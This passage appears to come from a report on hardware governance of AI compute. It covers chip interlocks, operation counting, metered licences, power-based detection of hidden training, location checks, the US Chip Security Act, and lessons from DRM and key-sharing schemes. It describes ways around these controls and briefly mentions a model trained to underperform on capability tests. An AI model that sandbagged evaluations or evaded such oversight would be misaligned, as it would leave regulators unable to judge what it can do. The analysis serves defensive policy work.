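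A program can check a signature, or compare a time, distance or count with a fixed limit, but it can't check safety this way. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could instead test a model regularly during training, and stop if its score on some dangerous skill passes a threshold. They add that a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that anyone can list every worrying capability in advance. A chip can enforce a precise rule such as "the score stays below 50", but a model that meets the rule can still be dangerous.

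### How far this is from proof-carrying code

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called for chips that run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Current designs would mostly check signatures and counts instead, and their rules limit how much computing a developer does more than they limit what the resulting model can do.

Training a harmless translation model uses much the same multiplications as training a dangerous model. They differ in the data and in the numbers the model learns. A developer could prove that a program performs at most 10²⁰ operations and sends its results only to certain chips, but proving that the trained model won't help anyone make a weapon would require a specification that nobody has written.

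FlexHEG is a design that puts accelerators and a small guarantee processor in a tamper-protected enclosure. Its closest equivalent to proof-carrying code is what Petrie and Aarne call static declaration. The developer submits a complete list of the planned calculations and data transfers. The guarantee processor checks the list against the rule before the work starts, then makes sure the accelerator follows the list. For example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations. The guarantee processor can add up such figures itself, so it doesn't need a proof from the developer.

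Static declaration works only if the developer can list the steps in advance. Many large models don't allow this, because they send each piece of data through different parts of the network depending on its content. For these, the developer would declare each step as it happens. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second. A cluster of 100,000 would produce about a gigabyte a second, which is too much for each guarantee processor to store, so the processors would have to analyse the records jointly. Petrie and Aarne consider automated checking of these records the most valuable research goal for FlexHEG, and say it still needs significant work.

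### Where the guarantee processor could go

The guarantee processor can only judge the data it sees, and that depends on its position.

| Position | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip itself | Direct access to the chip's state, and wires that are hard to reach | Needs the manufacturer's help, and new hardware there can't be added to existing chips |
| In the chip's main memory | Sees the model's weights, the numbers it has learned | Memory with its own processor is still in development |
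| In the network card | Sees all traffic that passes through the card, and can be replaced separately | Has to keep up with very fast connections |
| In the server's management module | Easy to replace | Isn't on the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |

Petrie and Aarne call the device an interlock if all data and instructions have to pass through it to reach the accelerator. The interlock does the same job as the switch between the vehicle's planner and its motor, because it can withhold the next batch of data regardless of which program the owner has loaded. It can also work without information about the chip's internal design, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal it.

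Encrypting and authenticating the data that moves in and out of a chip would slow the chip down. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators, and 128 with the rest of the server. Encrypting and authenticating each byte takes roughly 75 simple operations, and the chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. Protecting the memory traffic would therefore take about 11% of the chip's computing power (3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵). Protecting the links to neighbouring accelerators would take 3%, and the connection to the rest of the server 0.5%. Special encryption circuits could do this work instead.

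Petrie and Aarne therefore think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Some cards already encrypt traffic at these speeds, and Amazon is fitting its own cards to Nvidia racks. But accelerators in the same rack can exchange data over faster links that bypass the card, so an interlock on the card would have to treat those accelerators as one unit and count everything they do.

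### Which measurements to trust

A measurement is more trustworthy if it happens inside the enclosure and relies less on parts the owner could alter. Traffic through an interlock is good evidence because the interlock handles the data itself. Instructions sent to the accelerator are useful evidence only if the accelerator carries them out. The memory holds the model's weights, but a network card reads it through several other components, any of which could return false data if compromised.

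The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand a determined attacker. Power use is harder to fake without altering the hardware, but it shows only roughly what work the chip is doing.

The guarantee processor can also check some of the accelerator's results by recalculating them. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main units. If it recalculates each result with a probability of 1/192, and an owner falsifies 1,000 results, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This works only if the owner can't predict which results it will recalculate.

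### Limiting which chips work together

Suppose a company may link at most 1,000 accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the company declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor requests permission from a licensing authority and receives the public keys of the approved recipients. It uses these keys to send the recipients the temporary key for its outgoing data. Other accelerators can't read the data even if they receive it.

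The authority has to look at the whole declared network, because limiting each accelerator to a few partners wouldn't limit the size of the cluster. If accelerator A may exchange data only with B, and B only with A and C, then A and C can still work on the same model through B.

Network limits could also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. A low limit on data transfer might not stop such training, and a very low one would interfere with legitimate scientific computing.

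### Counting operations across many chips

Large training runs use many accelerators, so a rule about total computation needs a shared count. If each accelerator added the total it received to its own, it would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000.

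Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced its data:

1. At the start, the owner turns the accelerator off and on to erase its memory. The interlock takes a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock counts its own accelerator's operations.
3. It sends its whole list of counts along with any data.
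4. A receiving interlock compares the two lists and keeps the higher count for each accelerator.

| Event | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty |
| A sends its result to B, and B performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

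A's list now correctly adds up to 3,500. B's still adds up to 3,000, which is also correct because A's last 500 operations can't have influenced B's data. A list for a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they usually exchange.

A developer could try to hide earlier work by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it into a new session as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or its hash had been public for perhaps three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁷ would need ten sessions, and the waits between sessions would add more than two years.

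The rule for combining lists is a few lines of arithmetic, so a builder could prove it correct. The second step is weaker because Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can count its own accelerator's operations. They suggest using performance counters, inspecting the instructions or estimating from power use, each of which has the weaknesses described above. The specification must also define what counts as an operation, since an H100 can do far more calculations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

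Even an exact count measures capability only indirectly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around a training limit. For example, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question.

### Metered licences

A metered licence lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until it receives another. Some people call a steady supply of such licences a "crypto drip". A simple version works like this:

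1. The chip creates a fresh random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a message containing that number and an allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its permanent memory and adds the allowance to its counter.
4. The counter goes down with each operation. At zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice or on another chip. The message can travel by any route, so even a chip without an internet connection can receive a licence.

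If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and each licence covers 10²⁰ operations, a licence lasts 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs a million such licences. Split across 100,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days and use ten licences per chip.

If the authority stops issuing licences, chips in continuous use will all stop within 2.9 days. But an owner could leave chips idle and save up licences for later, so each licence should also have an expiry date. The authority knows how many licences it has issued, but not whether a million licences went to one large training run or a month of answering customers' questions. To tell which, it would also need the shared count or some other evidence about the workload.

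*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each circuit checks licences and blocks an essential piece of logic when its allowance runs out. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable many circuits, though all are exposed on the chip's surface.

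Another proposal, offline licensing, would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. The chip in the example would then need about 290 days to perform 10²⁰ operations. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but an AI licence may have to withstand attacks by a state that owns the chip.

### Prototypes and measurements from outside

Nobody has demonstrated the whole FlexHEG system. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested how much such measurements can reveal, using a current probe clamped to the supply of one Nvidia H200.

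Kimpson recorded a chip's electrical current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, answering requests or training a small language model. A detector built using only recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

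One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If the observed rate were typical, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine this signal with others.

The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds' worth, to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a run where training and permitted work shared the chip at full speed. It also flagged permitted work less often, so an inspector would have noticed nothing wrong. Kimpson didn't test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it. The probe can report forbidden training but can't stop it.

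### Proofs compared with random re-runs

A cryptographic proof could show that a developer carried out the declared training without revealing the data or the model. So far such proofs require a great deal of computation. FlashProve, for example, multiplies the computation for a language model's reply by about 72. If proofs of training multiplied it by the same factor, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take about 5.7 years.

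Training is probably harder to prove. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving that someone trained a neural network correctly. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. Large language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and their training takes many steps.

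Re-running random samples takes much less computation. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy. The inspector later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and compares the results. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer similarly checks a company's training and inference records by re-running blocks of the work in a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the records. The recalculated numbers only have to match within a tolerance, because different hardware rounds them differently. Each block can be checked separately, so many computers can share the job.

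Suppose a training run has 100,000 blocks and the developer has falsified 1% of them. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false block, and re-running it takes 0.3% of the original computation. But if the developer has falsified only one block, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it, whereas a proof covers every block. Re-running a sample is therefore better when cheating would have to affect a large part of the computation, which is likely for a secret training run but not for a single altered answer.

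Both methods check only the work that the developer declares. The inspector also needs evidence that the chips weren't doing something else, such as a count of their total operations. The re-run exposes the model and data to whoever operates the checking computer, and the recent attacks on trusted execution environments make it harder to promise to keep them private.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the outgoing cables computes a hash of each message and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the messages and may later have to produce some of them for a re-run. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the inspector receives, so the device can't pass on trade secrets undetected.

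The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in fields that network software normally fills with arbitrary numbers. It controls the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then they combine the two, so neither can control the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device should make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out over the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the run itself.

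Proposals for international agreements rely more on inspectors than on cryptographic proofs. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of training, three include re-runs, and three include offline licences.

### Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

Governments and manufacturers are starting by checking where chips are, mainly to stop people from smuggling AI chips into China. Servers at known positions time the chip's signed replies. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so even at the speed of light, a round trip between them takes about 17 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the key that signed it is not in Shenzhen. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive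 sooner than light allows.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. A copied key would still defeat the check. The check also doesn't show what workload a chip is running, and a company in China can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet.

The Chip Security Act would turn such checks into a US legal requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It has these main terms:

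- Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country.
- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the approved site.
- Within the same year, the department must make a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering.
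- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years to require them, but doesn't have to.

Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. An operator who knows the inspection date can prepare, for example by bringing diverted chips back. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. An earlier version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism, and stronger ones might now take about four years. The department could fix both problems itself by ordering surprise inspections and acting before the deadlines.

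The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

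Nvidia already has software for basic tracking, which fits Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Nvidia has decided to require it for foreign companies that rent out AI chips, so that the US government can audit locations. The announcement doesn't show that the software would still work if a chip's owner tried to defeat it.

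On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's unnamed sources say that the group includes the Chip Security Act, that Scott's approval was the last needed to include it, and that the bills changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, the act was not yet law because Congress hadn't released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for the past half century.

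Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the chip couldn't connect until someone had verified the licence.

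## Deciding who holds the keys

Whoever issues a chip's operating licence can also refuse to renew it. Petrie and colleagues say a general licence requirement is effectively a remote off-switch. They add that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because its owner can block any message telling it to stop. The warehouse vehicle needs no licence, but several people still have power over it.

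| Power | In the warehouse | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approving specifications | Deciding what the stopping rule says | Leaving out a danger that is expensive to prevent |
| Signing checkers | Certifying the program that checks proofs | Certifying a version with a known flaw |
| Issuing device keys | Vouching that a controller is genuine | Vouching for an imitation |
| Updating rules | Sending the vehicle a new stopping rule | Weakening the rule for a favoured customer |
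| Revoking | Cancelling a controller's key | Shutting out a competitor's vehicles |
| Overriding in an emergency | Moving a vehicle that the checker has stopped | Using the override every day to save time |

A proof shows only that a command obeys a rule, so it doesn't remove these powers. The device still needs a way to identify which rule applies. The builder normally stores a public key in the device, which accepts any rule signed with the matching private key. If the holder of the private key signs the rule "every speed is safe", the planner can prove in one line that 10 metres per second is safe.

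The builder could leave out the key and make the rule and checker permanent, but then nobody could repair them. A vehicle with a permanent Lean kernel from early 2026 would still have all the soundness bugs that people found that summer. Even something meant to be permanent may be changed, as when most Ethereum users agreed to undo the DAO theft.

### The dispute over trusted computing

The personal computer industry had a similar argument in 2002. *Trusted Computing* (2003), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes the two main projects. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) wrote specifications for security hardware, and Microsoft planned an operating system project, Palladium, to use such new hardware. As Anderson notes in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, TCPA soon became the Trusted Computing Group, and Palladium became the Next-Generation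 Secure Computing Base. The Trusted Computing Group's best-known product is the TPM, the security chip that many computers use for remote attestation.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, first published his criticism in June 2002 as *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives the alliance's stated goal as "improved trust in the PC platform". In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that the machines would be more trustworthy for software companies and the entertainment industry, but less trustworthy for the people who owned them.

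The main effects he expected were copy protection that worked for music companies and customer lock-in for software companies, which could, for example, store documents in a form that only their own program could open. According to Neowin's summary of his argument, *MS Palladium protects IT vendors, not YOU*, the lock-in would grow with the number of applications that used the system and would favour established companies over new ones. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" because the computer would obey distant companies and could disobey its owner.

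An IBM author replied in *tcpa rebuttal* that it was absurd to condemn TCPA because it could run a bad application. Governments had used the same reasoning when they tried to ban encryption because terrorists could use it. The author personally thought copy protection was stupid, since it could never work and took away rights consumers already had.

The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. Encryption benefits whoever holds the key, but in trusted computing a device's owner doesn't hold the key that signs its reports. The owner can refuse to send a report, but a bank or film service can then refuse to deal with her.

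The Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a compromise called owner override. An owner physically at her computer could make the chip report any software she chose, even if different software was running. A remote intruder couldn't do this, so the reports would still reveal an attack to the owner and to anyone she wanted to inform. But no company could use the reports to dictate what software she ran.

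Owner override suits a home computer, where the main threat comes from outside. But it would make attestation useless to the warehouse's insurer, who wants protection against the owner, and to a state that wants to know what a rival's AI chips are doing. A system that serves either of them has to withhold some control from the owner, which raises the question of who gets that control and what limits them.

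Both sides were partly right. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM, which most people use to protect the keys to their own disks. By default, most PCs start only operating systems signed by Microsoft, but owners can usually turn off the check or add their own keys. Reports to distant companies became routine on phones, where many banking apps won't run if the owner has modified the operating system. In 2023 Google engineers proposed letting websites request similar reports from browsers. They dropped the plan within months, after critics warned that websites could use it to exclude unapproved browsers.

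### How long copy protection lasted

Copy protection is the largest experiment so far in making devices enforce rules against their owners.

| System | In use from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CSS, for DVDs | 1996 | Programmers published a tool that decrypted discs in 1999 |
| HDCP, for the connection between player and screen | About 2000 | Somebody published the master key in 2010 |
| AACS, for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | Users extracted keys from playback software within about a year |
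| Xbox One, a games console | 2013 | Nobody had shown a way to play pirated games ten years later |

The first three systems put secret keys in products that anyone could buy. A DVD player has to use its key to show a film, so the key is somewhere in the machine. Any owner can spend years looking for it, and only one has to succeed. The makers of AACS could cancel a stolen key so that it wouldn't open new discs, but people kept extracting others. In 2001, researchers showed that HDCP's master key could be calculated from the keys of about 40 devices.

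The Xbox One shows that failure can be avoided. Its designers assumed the owner was the attacker and built the protection into the processor. They also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own programs, which removed one common reason for breaking in. The maintenance mode proposed earlier for the vehicle would serve the same purpose.

A proof checker is less vulnerable to key theft than a DVD player, because it needs only a public key to recognise approved rules, and a public key is useless to a thief. The history of copy protection is a stronger warning about attestation, which depends on a secret in the device. It also shows the risk of tampering, since many console owners fitted chips that bypassed a check without learning any secret.

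The consequences of a single break also differ. A film copied from one player can spread to everyone, whereas altering a vehicle affects only that vehicle. AI models are more like films. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the governance part of the FlexHEG study, notes that someone may only have to compromise one device to take a powerful model out of the protected system.

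### Laws against circumvention

Governments added legal protection to these weak locks. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools to break them. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2001.

The bans soon affected researchers. In 2001 a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry threatened legal action, though they presented it a few months later. That July the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov, who had come to the United States to give a talk on e-book protection. A jury acquitted his employer the following year.

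Repair became harder because cars and tractors also run copyrighted software, so a mechanic who bypassed a software lock to diagnose a fault could break the law. US officials now grant exemptions for repair and for good-faith security research. They reconsider these every three years, and the exemptions generally don't allow anyone to sell the tools an ordinary owner would need.

If governments protected proof-gated devices in the same way, they would discourage the people most likely to report a faulty checker. For FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie instead propose letting researchers obtain randomly selected devices to attack, and rewarding authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, for getting past the controls on production. They would also publish those controls. Secrecy would achieve little, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would already know how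 the controls worked. A law could still punish someone who disables a vehicle's checker and then drives the vehicle among people, while protecting anyone who opens a controller to study or repair it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authority. The National Security Agency had designed the encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each stored half of it in a two-of-two scheme, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

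The split gave citizens limited protection because both agencies belonged to the same government. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone that the US government could listen to.

Every call also carried a field that identified the chip to the police, with a 16-bit checksum to prevent forgery. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could produce a false field that passed the check. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so his equipment took about 42 minutes on average to find a false field that worked. A call made with one was still encrypted, but the police couldn't decrypt it. Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

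Unlike Clipper, a proof-gated device doesn't need to give anyone access to private conversations. But Clipper still shows that dividing a key helps only if the holders have different interests, and that keeping a design secret can prevent others from finding a simple mistake.

### Certification authorities

Customers who can't examine a checker themselves will rely on a certification authority to vouch for it with a signature. Web browsers already work this way. When someone visits her bank's website, the browser looks for a certificate in which an authority confirms that the site's public key belongs to the bank.

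In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. An Iranian user noticed because Google's browser had a built-in list of Google's real keys. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government, which relied on them for its services, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

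Browsers accepted certificates from any of many authorities for almost any website, so DigiNotar could issue one for Google despite having no special connection with the company. Everyone's security therefore depended on the weakest authority. Similarly, if a vehicle accepts checkers certified by any of 50 laboratories, an attacker can choose which laboratory to break into or bribe.

The main remedy on the web is a public log. Authorities submit each certificate to logs that anyone can read and that only grow, and since 2018 Google's browser has rejected new certificates without evidence that they were submitted. Google can therefore see any certificate issued in its name. Checking that a certificate is in a log takes little data because the log hashes its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single value remains. Proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes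 20 hashes (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million), or 640 bytes.

The vehicle could reject any new rule or checker that hasn't been in a public log for at least a week. An attacker with a stolen signing key would then have to publish any change at least a week before the vehicle accepted it. This only helps if somebody reads the log, and a dishonest log operator could show the vehicle one version and the public another. Several independent organisations should therefore compare and sign the log's final value.

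Signing companies also have to obey the law where they operate. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order that required Apple to write and sign software to weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. The result might have been different with another company or in another country's courts, and the order might have been secret.

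A state can also try to influence the specification itself. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. To make this harder, they would have experts from rival states justify every design choice to each other. Regulation can also fail when companies gain influence over the regulator. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its own government.

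### Nvidia and China

These worries became a trade issue in 2025. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches and never should. He argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch, and cited Clipper as a warning. He did not object to optional software that lets customers monitor or disable their own devices.

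The denial may well be true, but Chinese customers can't easily check it. Much of the design is secret, and Nvidia's H100, for example, starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could therefore add a restriction later, or a government could order it to. Reber's distinction between the customer's software and a permanent switch is useful, but it also rules out most of what hardware enforcement would need, because a licence doesn't bind an owner who can turn it off.

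### Rules for changing the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which govern changes to other contracts. They suggest that a meta-contract might define a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values.

A device can count votes, but nobody knows how to write "basic human values" as a formula. Between these extremes there are useful rules that a checker could enforce. One is that a new contract must be at least as strict as the old one. If *Old*(*s*, *c*) means that the old rule permits command *c* in state *s*, the obligation is that for every *s* and *c*,

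*New*(*s*, *c*) ⇒ *Old*(*s*, *c*).

Suppose the warehouse wants to allow for a wet floor by assuming a braking deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. This changes the rule from 0.2*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ *d* to 0.2*v* + *v*²/3 ≤ *d*. Since *v*²/4 is never greater than *v*²/3, any speed that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. Once the device has checked a proof of this, it can require fewer people to approve the change than it would for one that loosens the rule. It should switch to the new rule only when the vehicle is stationary, because a moving vehicle that obeyed the old rule might be going too fast for the new one.

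Stricter rules aren't always better, since a rule that forbids all movement would also pass. The meta-contract could therefore make tightened rules expire after two weeks unless more people confirm them.

Aarne and Petrie describe an opposite ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive. This protects owners from later governments that want more control, and it can work by letting owners ignore updates. It suits a world that starts with very strict limits on AI chips after a serious incident and then relaxes them. But owners could also ignore an update that closes a loophole.

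David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG went further, permanently limiting future rules so that governments could never make chips report to them. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably infeasible in early versions for three reasons. Somebody would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "reporting back" precisely, in a language that could still express every useful rule. The firmware enforcing the limits would have to be right the first time, because nobody could replace it. And the people with the power to set rules might not agree to the limits.

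### Five signatures out of seven

A simpler limit is to require several key holders to agree. Suppose the vehicle stores the public keys of seven holders: the warehouse, the manufacturer, the insurer, the workers' representatives, a safety regulator, a testing laboratory and an independent engineer. It accepts a new rule only if at least five different holders have validly signed it.

Any five who collude can change the rule however they like. Any three can block every change, because only four signatures are left. In general, a *k*-of-*n* scheme needs *k* holders to make a change and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few: if two of the seven refuse, the other five can still go ahead.)

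The next table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt when somebody proposes a harmful change, and a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable when the vehicle needs a repair. It also assumes that the holders act independently.

| Signatures needed | Corrupt holders who can force a change | Chance of this | Holders who can block a repair | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
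| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 0.018% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

Requiring five of seven holders to approve a change gives good protection against harmful changes, but about one urgent repair in 39 would fail. Suppose someone finds a soundness bug in the vehicle's checker. The manufacturer, the warehouse and the insurer might all refuse the repair because it would take every vehicle out of service for a day. The device can't make an exception for repairs, since it can't tell a repair from an attack described as one. But it could let any two holders impose a temporary low speed limit if they supply a proof that the new rule is stricter. This would reduce the danger while the holders debated the repair.

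The figures are too optimistic if the holders depend on each other. The Ronin network, which moved money between blockchains, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company held four of them and still had access to a fifth it had once borrowed. In March 2022, thieves broke into its systems and stole more than $600 million. The vehicle's manufacturer might similarly pay the laboratory and employ the independent engineer.

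Holders can also be unavailable for ordinary reasons. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, protects the backup of its most important signing key with a scheme that requires five of seven holders, who live in different countries. In February 2020 a routine signing started several days late because nobody could open a safe.

### Threshold signatures

The seven holders could instead use a threshold signature, in which they jointly produce one ordinary signature and nobody ever has the whole private key. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a line. For a two-of-three scheme, suppose the secret is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each holder one point on the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*:

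- *f*(1) = 10
- *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The first two holders can calculate the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 here, and then the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one line through her point. A five-of-seven scheme uses a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers, can create the shares without a dealer, and let the holders combine partial signatures without calculating the secret.

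The device then needs only one public key and one signature check, and the holders can replace a member without changing any device. But the finished signature doesn't show which five holders took part. Separate signatures take more space but let a court or the public see who approved a harmful rule, so they are probably better for the vehicle and for any agreement between states.

### Updates between rival states

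Governments might hold the keys for AI chips. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each change to the rules. A larger group might vote by supermajority, but then the others could pass a rule to slow down the chips of a state that lacked the votes to block it. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, while smaller states could share one.

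The drawback of a veto is that the approver least worried about a risk decides whether any rule addresses it.

Owners also have to install the updates. Aarne and Petrie would give each one a limited life, such as three months, after which a chip without a newer version stops working. But then any approver could threaten to let everyone's chips expire. To prevent this, a smaller number of approvers could extend the current version. The right number is hard to choose:

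- If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.
- If there are three approvers and an extension takes two signatures, any two can hold the third to ransom.

Chips could report which version they run, but a state might claim that chips with the old version were lost in transit. Another possibility is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that to further research.

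The worst case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then veto every change and leave its rivals bound by rules that it no longer follows. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would be tempted to break an agreement. Keeping to it is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, defection doesn't pay as long as

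*W* × (1 − *D*) × *p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, this holds for *p* below about 0.74. With *W* = 2 the limit falls to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes defection look less attractive than it probably is. A secret way around everyone's controls raises *p*, so Aarne and Petrie think agreements in which chips only report what they do may be more stable than those in which chips enforce rules.

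### A means of universal control

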